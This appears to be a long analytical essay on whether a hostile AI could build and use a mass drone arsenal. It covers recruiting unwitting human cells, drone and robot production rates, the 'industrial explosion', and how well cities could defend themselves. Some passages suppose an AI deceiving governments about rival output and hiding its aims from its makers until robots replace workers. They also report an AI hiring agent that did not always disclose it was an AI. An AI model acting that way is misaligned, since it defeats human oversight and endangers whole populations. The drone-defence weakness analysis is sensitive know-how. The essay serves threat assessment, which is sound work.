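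An AI would also need people to receive and store the goods, arm the drones and move them to launch sites. Robots can't yet do this reliably in unfamiliar places. The couple in Russia prepared about 50 drones per person per year. At that pace, it would take 270 to 400 people to prepare 20,000 to 30,000 drones in 18 months, and most of them would realise they were handling weapons. A factory would need fewer people per drone but would be harder to hide.

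Explosives would be harder to get than drones. Ukraine and Israel had their own arsenals, but an AI would depend on people who make or guard explosives. Governments watch those people much more closely than they watch drone buyers.

An AI would also have to work out which recruits to trust. The Mossad's psychologists observed recruits in person, and its examiners gave them repeated lie-detector tests. Former officers told ProPublica that recruits were motivated by hatred of the regime, money or medical treatment for a relative, but that trust in their handler mattered most. An AI could build such relationships with many people at once, by text or voice, and pose as a spy agency or a rebel movement. But it would struggle to tell whether a recruit was also talking to the police.

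### AI agents that hire people

AI agents have already hired people for ordinary work. Andon Labs, which runs the drone benchmark that GPT-6 Astra passed, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It didn't always say it was an AI.

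Luna was worse at managing than at hiring. It tried to get a painter in Afghanistan to do the shopfront, lost the staff rota and forgot its own rules on lateness until Andon Labs reminded it. People prompted every important decision, and Andon Labs legally employed the staff. Newer models have surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna ran on, and would probably make fewer mistakes, but a secret arms network could survive far fewer mistakes than a shop can.

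The website RentAHuman lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. Semafor reports that the site has more than 11,000 ads, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid somebody to deliver beer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied 303 of the site's ads in February 2026. About a third had come through software channels, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The ads attracted more than 50,000 applications, although applicants had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was hiring.

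Few of these jobs seem to have led to any work. Only 37 of the 303 ads were marked "completed", and 35 of those listed no worker. Mehta and Deshkumar also couldn't rule out that people were behind the ads posted by software. The study shows that many people will apply for a small job from a stranger who may be an AI, which is weak evidence that they would store weapons for one.

Today's models may refuse to help acquire weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that another of Andon Labs' agents refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authorisation when about 25 of the magazine's journalists tested it. These refusals suggest that criminals would have trouble getting an AI's help, but they are much weaker evidence about how a misaligned AI would act when buying weapons for its own purposes.

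An AI might also find helpers who already want to hurt people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him, and he was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence in December 2021. Chail was mentally ill, acted alone and came up with the plan himself, so his case is very different from an AI recruiting a disciplined team.

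### Could an AI run hundreds of separate cells?

Krook argues that an AI could commit crimes through hired workers who each do one task and don't know its purpose. Ukraine and Israel both used unwitting drivers in this way. An AI might therefore be able to run a larger operation than past ones, using hundreds of cells or front companies that knew nothing about one another. A spy agency has too few trusted officers to do this, but an AI could assign a copy of itself to each one.

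The more cells an AI runs, the more likely it is that at least one will be discovered. Suppose it runs 200 cells, each as large as Spiderweb, and the police have a 2 per cent chance of discovering each one before the attack. They would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would find four on average. Two per cent is probably too low, given that one of Spiderweb's drivers saw the drones and another's cargo blew up. Still, if the police found only four cells, the AI could attack with the other 196.

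If investigators found one cell, they would probably find others. Purchases, payments and deliveries leave records, and a single AI might order, pay and write in similar ways across all its cells, so investigators would know what to look for. Governments could then warn sellers and delivery companies. If the AI ran on its developer's servers, the developer might have logs of its instructions. Hiring sites could also screen their ads. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules for spotting fraud and other abuse would have flagged 17 per cent of the ads they studied, with one false alarm, but RentAHuman had no such screening.

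Tracing can be slow, though. Investigators traced some of Islamic State's drones to their sellers only after finding them on the battlefield. Investigators in a separate case identified different companies, so each group had probably found only part of the network. In Japan, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo began making nerve gas in 1993 and killed people with it in 1994. Police raided its main compound only in March 1995, two days after it attacked the Tokyo underground. A few hundred drones could escape notice in the same way, but tens of thousands could do so only if police missed the signs in many places at once.

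An AI would need fewer helpers if it could buy finished weapons. Turchin cites a prediction that terrorists will be able to buy thousands or even millions of killer drones on black markets. So far, the armed groups with the largest arsenals have relied on a state to supply them.

An AI might therefore get further by offering its services to a government or an armed group that already holds territory. It would gain access to workshops, explosives and people willing to fight. But the drones would belong to allies with their own aims, and foreign governments would probably know about them, as they know about the Houthis' drones.

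## How fast could an AI have drones and robots built?

A government that believes the weapons are its own can build far more of them than any secret network could. Russia and Ukraine have shown how fast ordinary factories run by people can expand in wartime, and their pace is the benchmark for anything an AI might add.

### How many drones Ukraine makes

On 15 July 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and plans to make 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). A month earlier he had forecast 10 million for the whole of 2026 and said Ukraine could double that (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*), so neither number is a count of finished drones.

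Most of the lower figures for 2026 cover only FPV drones. *Pentagon Admits US Drone Production Remains Far Behind Ukraine* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives 6 to 7 million. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated 8 to 9 million in late November, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Both ranges are consistent with a total of 10 million.

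Ukraine's launches provide a rough check on the estimates. Its crews launched about 450,000 FPV drones in June, a rate of 5.4 million a year. If a quarter of drones still have faults that keep them on the ground, as in Jajcay's unit, the crews would need about 7.2 million a year to launch that many. This is close to the middle of the estimates, so they are probably not greatly inflated.

Capacity is a different measure, of what factories could make if somebody paid them to. In January, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. By October the defence ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 but received only about 3.7 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026,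 says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Despite that headline, national production can't have grown that much, because 3.7 times the 2025 output would be nearly 15 million drones, more than anyone claims. The agency has probably taken over purchases that other buyers used to make.

In 2022 Ukraine's drone industry was small and losing money. It made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. If it reaches 10 million in 2026, output will have doubled about every ten months since 2023, with human workers and under bombardment. But drone output grew faster than the economy as a whole because the industry started from very little and Ukraine moved people, money and Chinese parts into it.

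### Russia, the United States and China

According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads in 2026 (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). That was about 3 million more FPV drones than it made the previous year (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). In June, Russia was on course to launch only 3.8 million, so it is either behind its plan or storing and losing a great many. The Russian defence ministry has said that drone deliveries more than doubled compared with 2025, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026).

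Russia's long-range drone production shows that output can fall far short of plans. In January Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). In October Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's output at about 10,000 a month, or some 330 a day, including unarmed decoys and scouting drones, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. The two estimates may not count the same things, but output was clearly far below 1,000 a day.

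Russia did change its mix of drones. About 4,000 of the monthly total were jet-powered models, which are harder to shoot down because they fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour. Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to making 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Ukraine launched an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

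The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Euromaidan Press. In July 2026 the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 FPV drones by February 2027. The American economy is far larger than Ukraine's, so the difference in drone output comes from how badly each country wants them.

China publishes no comparable figure for armed drones, but it dominates the civilian market. The Hoover Institution says the Chinese company DJI has 76 per cent of worldwide commercial sales of small drones.

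Prices vary enormously by type, and so do the quantities that factories make.

| Type | Rough price | Recent output |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $500 | 6 to 9 million expected in Ukraine in 2026 |
| Interceptor drone | Under $2,000 | No reliable total |
| Propeller-driven one-way attack drone | $20,000 to $70,000 | About 2,000 Geran-2s a month in Russia |
| Jet-powered one-way attack drone | Probably under $250,000 | About 4,000 a month in Russia |
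| Large reusable drone with missiles | About $30 million | A few hundred American Reapers in all |
| Humanoid robot | $30,000 to $150,000 to make | More than 16,000 worldwide in three months |

The jet drone price is a rough estimate. Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If Russia spent all of that on jet drones at the current rate of 4,000 a month, each would cost $250,000. The true price is probably well below this, because the money also has to cover the loitering munitions.

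### Could existing factories make a billion?

In *Factories First* (2025), Martin Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Gene Keselman, who teaches at MIT, argue that China's civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and make a billion armed drones annually. They calculate that this would take less than 1 per cent of China's assembly capacity and less than 5 per cent of its battery output. They think the United States could make a million drones in the first year, 10 million in the third and 100 million in the fifth.

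They reason that a small drone is a very simple product. An optimised FPV drone has about ten parts, counting the motors as one subsystem, while a car has 30,000. Car suppliers already make cameras and precision metal parts by the million, and moulding a billion plastic frames would use less than 1 per cent of the plastic America produces.

Some of Feldmann and Keselman's calculations are too optimistic. They say American car factories assemble 300 billion parts each year, so ten billion drone parts would be about 3 per cent of that total, not the 1 per cent they give. They estimate that a billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries, which is nearly a quarter of the roughly 1.1 terawatt-hours that Chinese factories made in 2024. Diverting that much would have noticeably affected makers of electric cars. Feldmann and Keselman also leave out explosives. They were arguing for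 a $25 to $30 billion American purchasing programme, so they had reason to stress what industry could do.

Even with these corrections, small drones are a tiny part of world manufacturing, and a large industrial country could make vastly more of them by making less of something else. Making a billion within a year seems unlikely, since Ukraine needed three years to increase production about twelvefold in the middle of a war. China could possibly make that many within several years if its government wanted them enough.

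### Where supplies run short

A drone factory can expand only as fast as its suppliers do. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* finds that nearly every drone on both sides in Ukraine contains materials or components from China, which makes about 90 per cent of the strong rare-earth magnets used in electric motors. A small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of these magnets. A billion drones with four motors each would need 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth to a quarter of what the world now makes in a year.

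Batteries depend on China for a similar reason. Lithium comes from several countries, but China refines about two thirds of it and makes more than 70 per cent of the graphite material for batteries. Ordinary cameras and simple chips are plentiful, but more capable drones also use specialised radio chips and infrared detectors, which let them see in the dark. These parts come from a handful of Western plants that would need years to expand.

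Carbon fibre limits production of larger drones. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, which describe a plant in Tatarstan that could raise the country's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent, but only by 2029. Carbon fibre is easier to replace than the magnets. Makers of cheap drones can often use plastic instead, and Russia builds some of its decoys from plywood and foam.

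Explosives production may be the hardest part to expand. A billion armed drones would need about 130 times as many warheads as Russia planned to make in 2026. Munitions plants are dangerous, so they tend to be slow to build and license. The US Army raised its production of large artillery shells from about 14,000 a month in 2022 to about 40,000 in 2025, well short of its goal of 100,000. Shell output therefore doubled roughly every two years, while Ukraine's drone output was doubling every ten months.

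A supplier can quickly hurt a single drone maker with export controls. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. CSIS expects that even modest Chinese restrictions, like those on graphite in 2023, could disrupt drone assembly within weeks.

But export controls have not stopped mass production in the war. China restricted exports of some drone parts in 2023 and 2024, and Ukraine's output kept growing. Ukrainian firms made only 14 per cent of the electric motors and 25 per cent of the flight controllers (the circuit boards that keep a drone stable) for the country's FPV drones, but parts still arrived through traders and third countries. China has never tried to cut off both armies completely. A determined embargo would probably work much better, unless the AI was working for the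 Chinese government or had its trust.

### The industrial explosion

An AI might escape some of these limits if it could expand the whole economy, including the mines and magnet plants. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how such an expansion might happen. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and to go more slowly than that self-improvement, because building robots takes longer than copying software.

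The first of the three stages needs no new robots. AI directs human workers, for example by following their work through phone cameras and microphones and giving advice in real time. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would roughly double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office jobs into manual work would double it again. The combined increase is twelvefold, which they round to ten.

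In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. To grow without human labour, a group of factories must together be able to make all the machines they contain, though no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom. Growth could speed up again because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones.

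Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year at the start of the second stage, compared with six years for the latest doubling. Both of their methods assume today's machines and unlimited AI labour to control them.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce each year with what they are worth. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar mistakenly write "bn" for both figures, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output were new factories and machines, manufacturers would double their buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

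The other way to estimate the speed is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as an unusually productive person, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because building new factories so quickly would be very expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the paid planners and engineers.

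They expect growth to accelerate afterwards. In many industries, costs halve after every one to five doublings of production, and cheaper robots would multiply faster. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. This is far more speculative than the first estimate, because nobody has built a machine that reproduces as these animals do.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They guess that raw materials won't stop the growth but want more research on this. They also warn that if one kind of equipment is slow to get cheaper, it could hold back everything else. The note's main text puts its main estimate, the initial doubling time, on the order of a year, but an appendix concludes that it would be "a few years".

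Two other weaknesses in the comparison of output with factory value suggest a longer doubling time. Much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build anything, and a bakery can't switch to making machine tools. Manufacturers' equipment also depends on mines, power stations and roads that the $5.4 trillion leaves out. The tenfold gain from the first stage probably counts some improvements twice, since well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers.

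A month earlier, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a broader case against such speed in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that organisations, laws and habits limit how fast people adopt a technology, however quickly it improves. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would soon make most factories ten times as productive. The argument is weaker in wartime, when governments suspend rules and pay for new plants, and weaker still if an AI can build factories to its own design.

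Fully capable robots also don't exist yet. Counterpoint estimates that shipments of humanoids roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but from a tiny base. In the third quarter, companies shipped about 5,300 a month. Output would have to double about every three and a half months to reach the million a month that *AI 2027* describes for the end of 2028. At the recent growth rate, it would reach that level in 2030.

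### From 10 million drones to a billion

Going from 10 million drones a year to a billion is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. If AI-directed workers first raised output tenfold, to 100 million a year, about 3.3 doublings would remain. The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time for one doubling | Starting from 10 million | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
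| Two years | 13 years | 6.6 years |
| Six years | 40 years | 20 years |

The right-hand column leaves out the time needed to achieve the tenfold gain, which could easily take years. The calculation also ignores shortages of magnets or explosives, and attacks on the factories. These omissions make production look faster than it would be. But the calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same time, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect each to be faster than the last.

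A bigger problem is that the calculation ties the number of drones to the number of robots. A country that wants more drones can take workers and materials from other industries, without waiting for its economy to grow. At the pace Ukraine has kept up since 2023, a hundredfold increase would take about five and a half years. Feldmann and Keselman's plan for the United States would go from a million drones to 100 million in four years. Neither Ukraine's expansion nor the plan involves self-copying robots.

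The industrial explosion therefore matters mainly because an AI might no longer need people to make its drones, and less because it could have more of them. Human workers might build a billion drones for a government they trusted, but they could strike, quit or leak documents if they learned what the drones were for. Robots that did all the work, from mining to shipping, would remove that risk for the AI and could replace its losses during a war with humanity.

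An AI that produced a billion drones a year would not necessarily have a billion ready to use, because batteries age and enemies learn to defeat old models, as Ukraine did with the slower Shaheds. If the AI built up its stock over several years, much of it might be obsolete, although civilians would be less able than an army to exploit that. How many drones an attacker would need to kill a large part of a population is a separate calculation.

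### Would people agree to it?

Governments have built millions of drones without an AI persuading them to. Each side's production gives the other a reason to make more. Zelensky responded to Russia's $12 billion plan by promising more interceptors. Feldmann and Keselman argue that only an equally cheap swarm can stop a cheap swarm, and that America must therefore be able to match China. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technology that an industrial explosion would bring, because the first country to get it might gain a decisive advantage.

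An AI that advised a government would only have to push it further in the direction it was already going. It could exaggerate a rival's output, much as the AI in *AI 2027* exploits fear of China. Officials might find the lie hard to detect, since even honest estimates of Russia's drone production differ widely from the number of drones it launches.

The size of the request would be harder to explain. A billion FPV drones at $500 each would cost $500 billion, around half of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Russia and Ukraine together launched about 750,000 FPV drones in June 2026, and at that rate a billion would last them more than a century. A general might accept a request for 20 million or even 100 million without suspicion, but would surely question a request for a billion.

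Robots would be easier to justify than weapons. Davidson and Hadshar point out that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone a standard of living that only the rich have now. Voters might therefore welcome robot factories even without an arms race. An AI could wait until the factories were running and then convert some of them to make weapons. Feldmann and Keselman see this flexibility as an advantage of drones, since new software could turn a weapon into a crop sprayer. Turning a crop sprayer into a weapon would also require warheads, so a government could make this much harder by keeping explosives under separate human control.

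People could also agree to expand production without putting one AI in charge of it. More than 160 companies make Ukraine's FPV drones, and an AI would have to deceive or control many of them to direct the country's output. Russia's long-range drones come mainly from one industrial zone in Tatarstan, where a single AI could more plausibly run everything. The second arrangement is more efficient and would tempt governments in a hurry.

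### How visible would it be?

Outsiders can usually see a large build-up of weapons. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence published estimates of Russia's monthly weapons output by type and put its stock of Geran attack drones at about 6,200. It also says it has obtained internal Russian documents showing production plans and budgets for 2027. Ukraine made these estimates even though Russia keeps such information secret and the two countries are at war. The estimates could be wrong by a wide margin, but no intelligence service would overlook a hundredfold increase, which would also show up in the world's markets for batteries and magnets.

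However, seeing the factories wouldn't reveal who controlled them, and the AI's aims would be much harder to discover than its output. If an AI built drones for a government under the cover of an arms race, that country's citizens might find the number of drones reassuring. Foreign spies would report that a rival was arming, and their own leaders might respond by building more drones.

If an AI openly turned against people, armies would attack its factories while they were still few. Factories, power lines and mines are large and can't move, and losing one supplier of an essential part can stop a whole production line. A hostile AI would do better to keep its makers' trust until robots could run and repair most of its supply chain. At a doubling time of one year, people would have years to notice how few humans the factories still needed.

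## How well can people defend themselves against mass drone attack?

Ukraine stops most of the long-range drones Russia launches at its cities. Its defences took years to build, and they destroy only a small fraction of the small drones Russia launches near the front. A city attacked by a hostile AI might face small drones launched from nearby without having had years to prepare.

### What each defence can stop

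Jamming costs little to sustain, because a jammer uses no ammunition and can affect every drone within range at once. Both armies in Ukraine use it all along the front. However, it can't stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or that navigate by camera, and it can disrupt the defenders' own radios. A drone that misses a power station because of jamming may also still fall on a house. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Ukraine came to rely more on jamming as Russia's nightly raids grew, aiming to make Shahed drones miss when there were too many to shoot down.

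Guns range from machine guns on pickup trucks to radar-guided cannon. Each protects only a small area, so Ukraine has spread them in deep belts behind its borders and front lines, according to RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026). A burst of machine-gun fire costs far less than a missile, but the drone has to come within range, and jet-powered drones often fly too high and too fast. They can leave gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026).

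Anti-aircraft missiles can reach drones that guns can't. According to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a missile for the NASAMS system costs about $1 million and a Patriot missile more than $3 million. An attacker can defeat missiles by sending more drones than the defender has missiles. CSIS reports that American factories make 48 of the most advanced Patriot missiles a month, while Russia makes thousands of long-range drones. According to RUSI, the Gulf states and American forces used so many Patriot missiles against Iran in 2026 that the missiles are now scarce worldwide.

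Ukraine uses thousands of interceptor drones, which ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026) says they cost up to $3,000 on average, and the defence news site TWZ gives about $1,000 for some models. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reports that the fastest typically reach 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, which is too slow to catch the newest Russian drones.

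A laser heats a drone until a vital part fails, which usually takes a few seconds. A shot uses a few dollars' worth of electricity, though the weapon can cost millions. Fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam, and a laser can attack only one drone at a time. If a laser has a range of two kilometres and needs five seconds for each drone, it can destroy 20 drones approaching together at 20 metres a second. Any others get past. Israel's army received its first Iron Beam laser for regular service in December 2025. Ukraine has a cheaper laser called Sunray, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). No country has enough lasers to cover its cities.

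High-power microwave weapons damage or disrupt electronics, so one pulse can stop many drones, including those that resist jamming. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said its Leonidas weapon had disabled 49 drones at once in a demonstration. The pulse weakens with distance and when it passes through walls, and it can harm other electronics nearby. The US Army paid $66 million for four prototypes in 2023, and armies still have very few of these weapons.

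Nets catch small drones before they reach a road or a trench. They need no electricity, and they work as well on fibre-optic and autonomous drones as on ordinary ones. Early in 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to protect about 4,000 kilometres of road with nets by the end of the year. Storms and explosions tear nets, small drones find gaps in them, and a 200-kilogram Shahed would go straight through them.

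Shelter protects people from more kinds of drone than any weapon does. Finland has shelter places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Few countries can shelter nearly as large a share of their population, but even an ordinary building protects people a good deal from small drones. The main weakness of shelter is that people can stay inside only as long as their water and food last.

### How many drones get through

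CSIS found that about 90 per cent of the one-way attack drones that Russia launched up to December 2024 failed to reach their targets. Ukraine's success rate then fell as Russia sent more drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) puts the interception rate at 80.2 per cent for December 2025 and 90 per cent for March 2026.

Interceptor drones contributed much to the recovery. By late February they accounted for about 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine shot down, according to *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Just Security reports that they made 70 per cent of the Shahed interceptions around Kyiv that month. Ukraine's defence minister said that the share of Shahed kills made by interceptor drones had doubled. Ukrinform's headline, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four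 months*, is misleading because the overall rate was already about 80 per cent and could not have doubled.

Jet-powered drones then made the defences less effective. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, finds from a database of Russian air strikes that the overall interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July. About 160 more drones got through in July than would have at June's rate. Ukraine now reports jet-powered drones separately, in figures from its president and commander-in-chief (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*), its armed forces (*Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026)) and its General Staff (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

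| 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Propeller drones stopped | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given | Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| A week in late November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | 80% | 95 to 100% | Fenbert |

All these figures come from Ukraine, and a drone that Ukraine didn't stop may still have missed its target. The early December figures come from a commander's remarks to reporters, so they are less reliable than the monthly count.

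If a defender destroys 90 per cent of drones instead of 95, twice as many get through. In October Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, which left 1,614, or about 52 a day. Fenbert reports that 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022, though missiles are partly responsible.

Iran's drones have mostly done worse. Israel's army said that none of the roughly 170 drones launched at Israel in April 2024 crossed into the country, and that about 99 per cent of more than 1,000 failed in June 2025. In the 2026 war, Breaking Defense (2026) reports, the United Arab Emirates said it had stopped 1,342 of the 1,422 drones it detected by 8 March, or 94 per cent. It then released fewer details. Janes reports that it had "engaged" 1,977 drones by 31 March, but it is unclear from this how many got through.

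These rates are high partly because the drones fly a long way over or towards prepared defenders. Suppose a drone has to cross five belts of guns and interceptors to reach a city, and each belt stops 37 per cent of the drones that reach it. Only one drone in ten gets past all five. If the attacker launches the drones from between the third and fourth belts, four in ten get through, and drones launched inside the city don't have to cross any belts.

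Short-range drones are much harder to shoot down. Ukraine destroyed 66,000 Russian copters, the type that includes most FPV drones, between January and July 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From 27,711 to 40,438 in two months* (2026). If Russia had launched FPVs throughout that period at the rate it reached in June, about 300,000 a month, it would have launched some 2.1 million, and the destroyed copters would be about 3 per cent of that. Jamming and faults certainly stopped many more, but some drones can't be jammed.

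### Does defence cost more than attack?

A defender can stop nearly every drone and still run out of money or missiles. The table compares the price of one shot with the price of the drone it is meant to stop, using $500 for an FPV drone and CSIS's estimate of $35,000 for a Shahed.

| Defence | Price of one shot | Compared with an FPV drone | Compared with a Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million to $5 million | 6,000 to 10,000 times as much | 86 to 143 times as much |
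| NASAMS missile | About $1 million | 2,000 times as much | 29 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $1,000 to $3,000 | 2 to 6 times as much | 3 to 9 per cent as much |

Shooting down a Shahed with interceptor drones therefore now costs less than building one. Even if Ukraine needed five $3,000 interceptors for each kill, it would spend $15,000 to destroy a drone that costs at least $20,000. Interceptors don't have this advantage against FPV drones, which cost less than any defence except jamming, nets, lasers and ordinary bullets. Each of those has serious limits.

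Fast drones push defenders back towards expensive weapons. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet drones threaten the cheap layer of defence that keeps the system affordable. F-16s now account for 40 per cent of the jet drones Ukraine shoots down, and the country's commander-in-chief says air-to-air missiles are in short supply. RUSI reports that pilots save missiles by using cannon and guided rockets against drones where they can, and that hunting drones wears out the aircraft.

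These ratios don't include the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A million-dollar missile that saves a full apartment block is well worth the money. But the defender can't get another thousand missiles by the following night, when the attacker can afford to send another thousand drones.

Production matters as much as price. Ukraine was making 1,500 interceptors a day by 7 January 2026, according to UNITED24 Media (2026), although Just Security puts the figure at up to 1,000. The higher rate comes to about 45,000 a month, which is more than four for every long-range drone Russia makes, but only one for every seven FPV drones Russia was on course to launch this year.

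### How long each answer takes

Both armies in Ukraine began using radio-controlled FPV drones in large numbers in 2023. By the following winter, jammers had spread along much of the front. Russia started flying fibre-optic drones in spring 2024 and used them heavily around its Kursk region later that year. Software that lets a drone finish an attack after losing its link also spread in this period. Jamming therefore worked best for less than a year before both armies started to get around it, though it still stops many ordinary drones.

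Nets gave partial protection against fibre-optic drones. Early in 2025, less than a year after the first of these drones appeared, Russian troops hung a net tunnel about two kilometres long over a road near Bakhmut, and Ukraine soon built its own. Covering thousands of kilometres of road has taken much longer.

The long-range contest followed a similar pattern. At one point, the German broadcaster DW reported that interceptors had shot down Shaheds only "several times". Zelensky set a production target for interceptors in July 2025, and about six months later factories were making 1,500 a day. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found that they began to work at scale in 2026. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May, but Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, and Russian launches then declined.

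Russia had already begun serial production of its answer, the jet-powered Geran-4, in January, according to Welsch, and its use of jet drones grew from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. Harasym and colleagues say Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate this. A faster interceptor made its first kills in September, but manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough new interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months. Meanwhile, Ukraine raised its success against jet drones from 55 to 80 per cent in about three months, much of it with F-16s.

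Most of these countermeasures took between three months and a year to have a large effect, even for countries that were fighting for survival and could study the enemy's wreckage. Armies can survive such delays because wars last for years. If an AI's attack lasted days, people would have to defend themselves with whatever they already had when it began.

### Does cheap autonomy help attackers or defenders more?

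Choussat argues that people could not protect whole cities from indiscriminate drones. Small drones are hard to tell from birds on radar, and buildings hide them. Drones guided by onboard software have no signal to jam. Microwave weapons need a clear line of sight, which is rare in a city. An interceptor also has to catch a drone as agile as itself, while the attacking drone only has to reach a person on foot.

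The greatest problem is coverage, because a defender has to protect every district while an attacker can send every drone to one. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres. If a defence post can detect and reach drones five kilometres away, about 11 posts could cover the city, ignoring overlaps. If buildings and low-flying approaches reduce that range to one kilometre, the city needs about 270. Each post also needs enough interceptors to hold out until help arrives.

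Defenders can mass-produce interceptors too, as Ukraine has and as Feldmann and Keselman want the United States to do. Neighbouring districts could also send interceptors to a district under attack, since one flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in two minutes.

Autonomy would help defenders with their biggest weakness, a shortage of crews for interceptor drones. Romanenko reports that the Ukrainian officer in charge of these drones said the problem was finding crews, not production, and appealed to gamers and IT specialists. Software that flew the interceptors would remove much of that shortage and could react faster than a person. Choussat's opponents add that small drones have short ranges, so defenders can concentrate on the ports, coasts and roads that attackers would have to use to reach a city. That helps against foreign attackers but much less against an AI using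 drones that are already inside the country.

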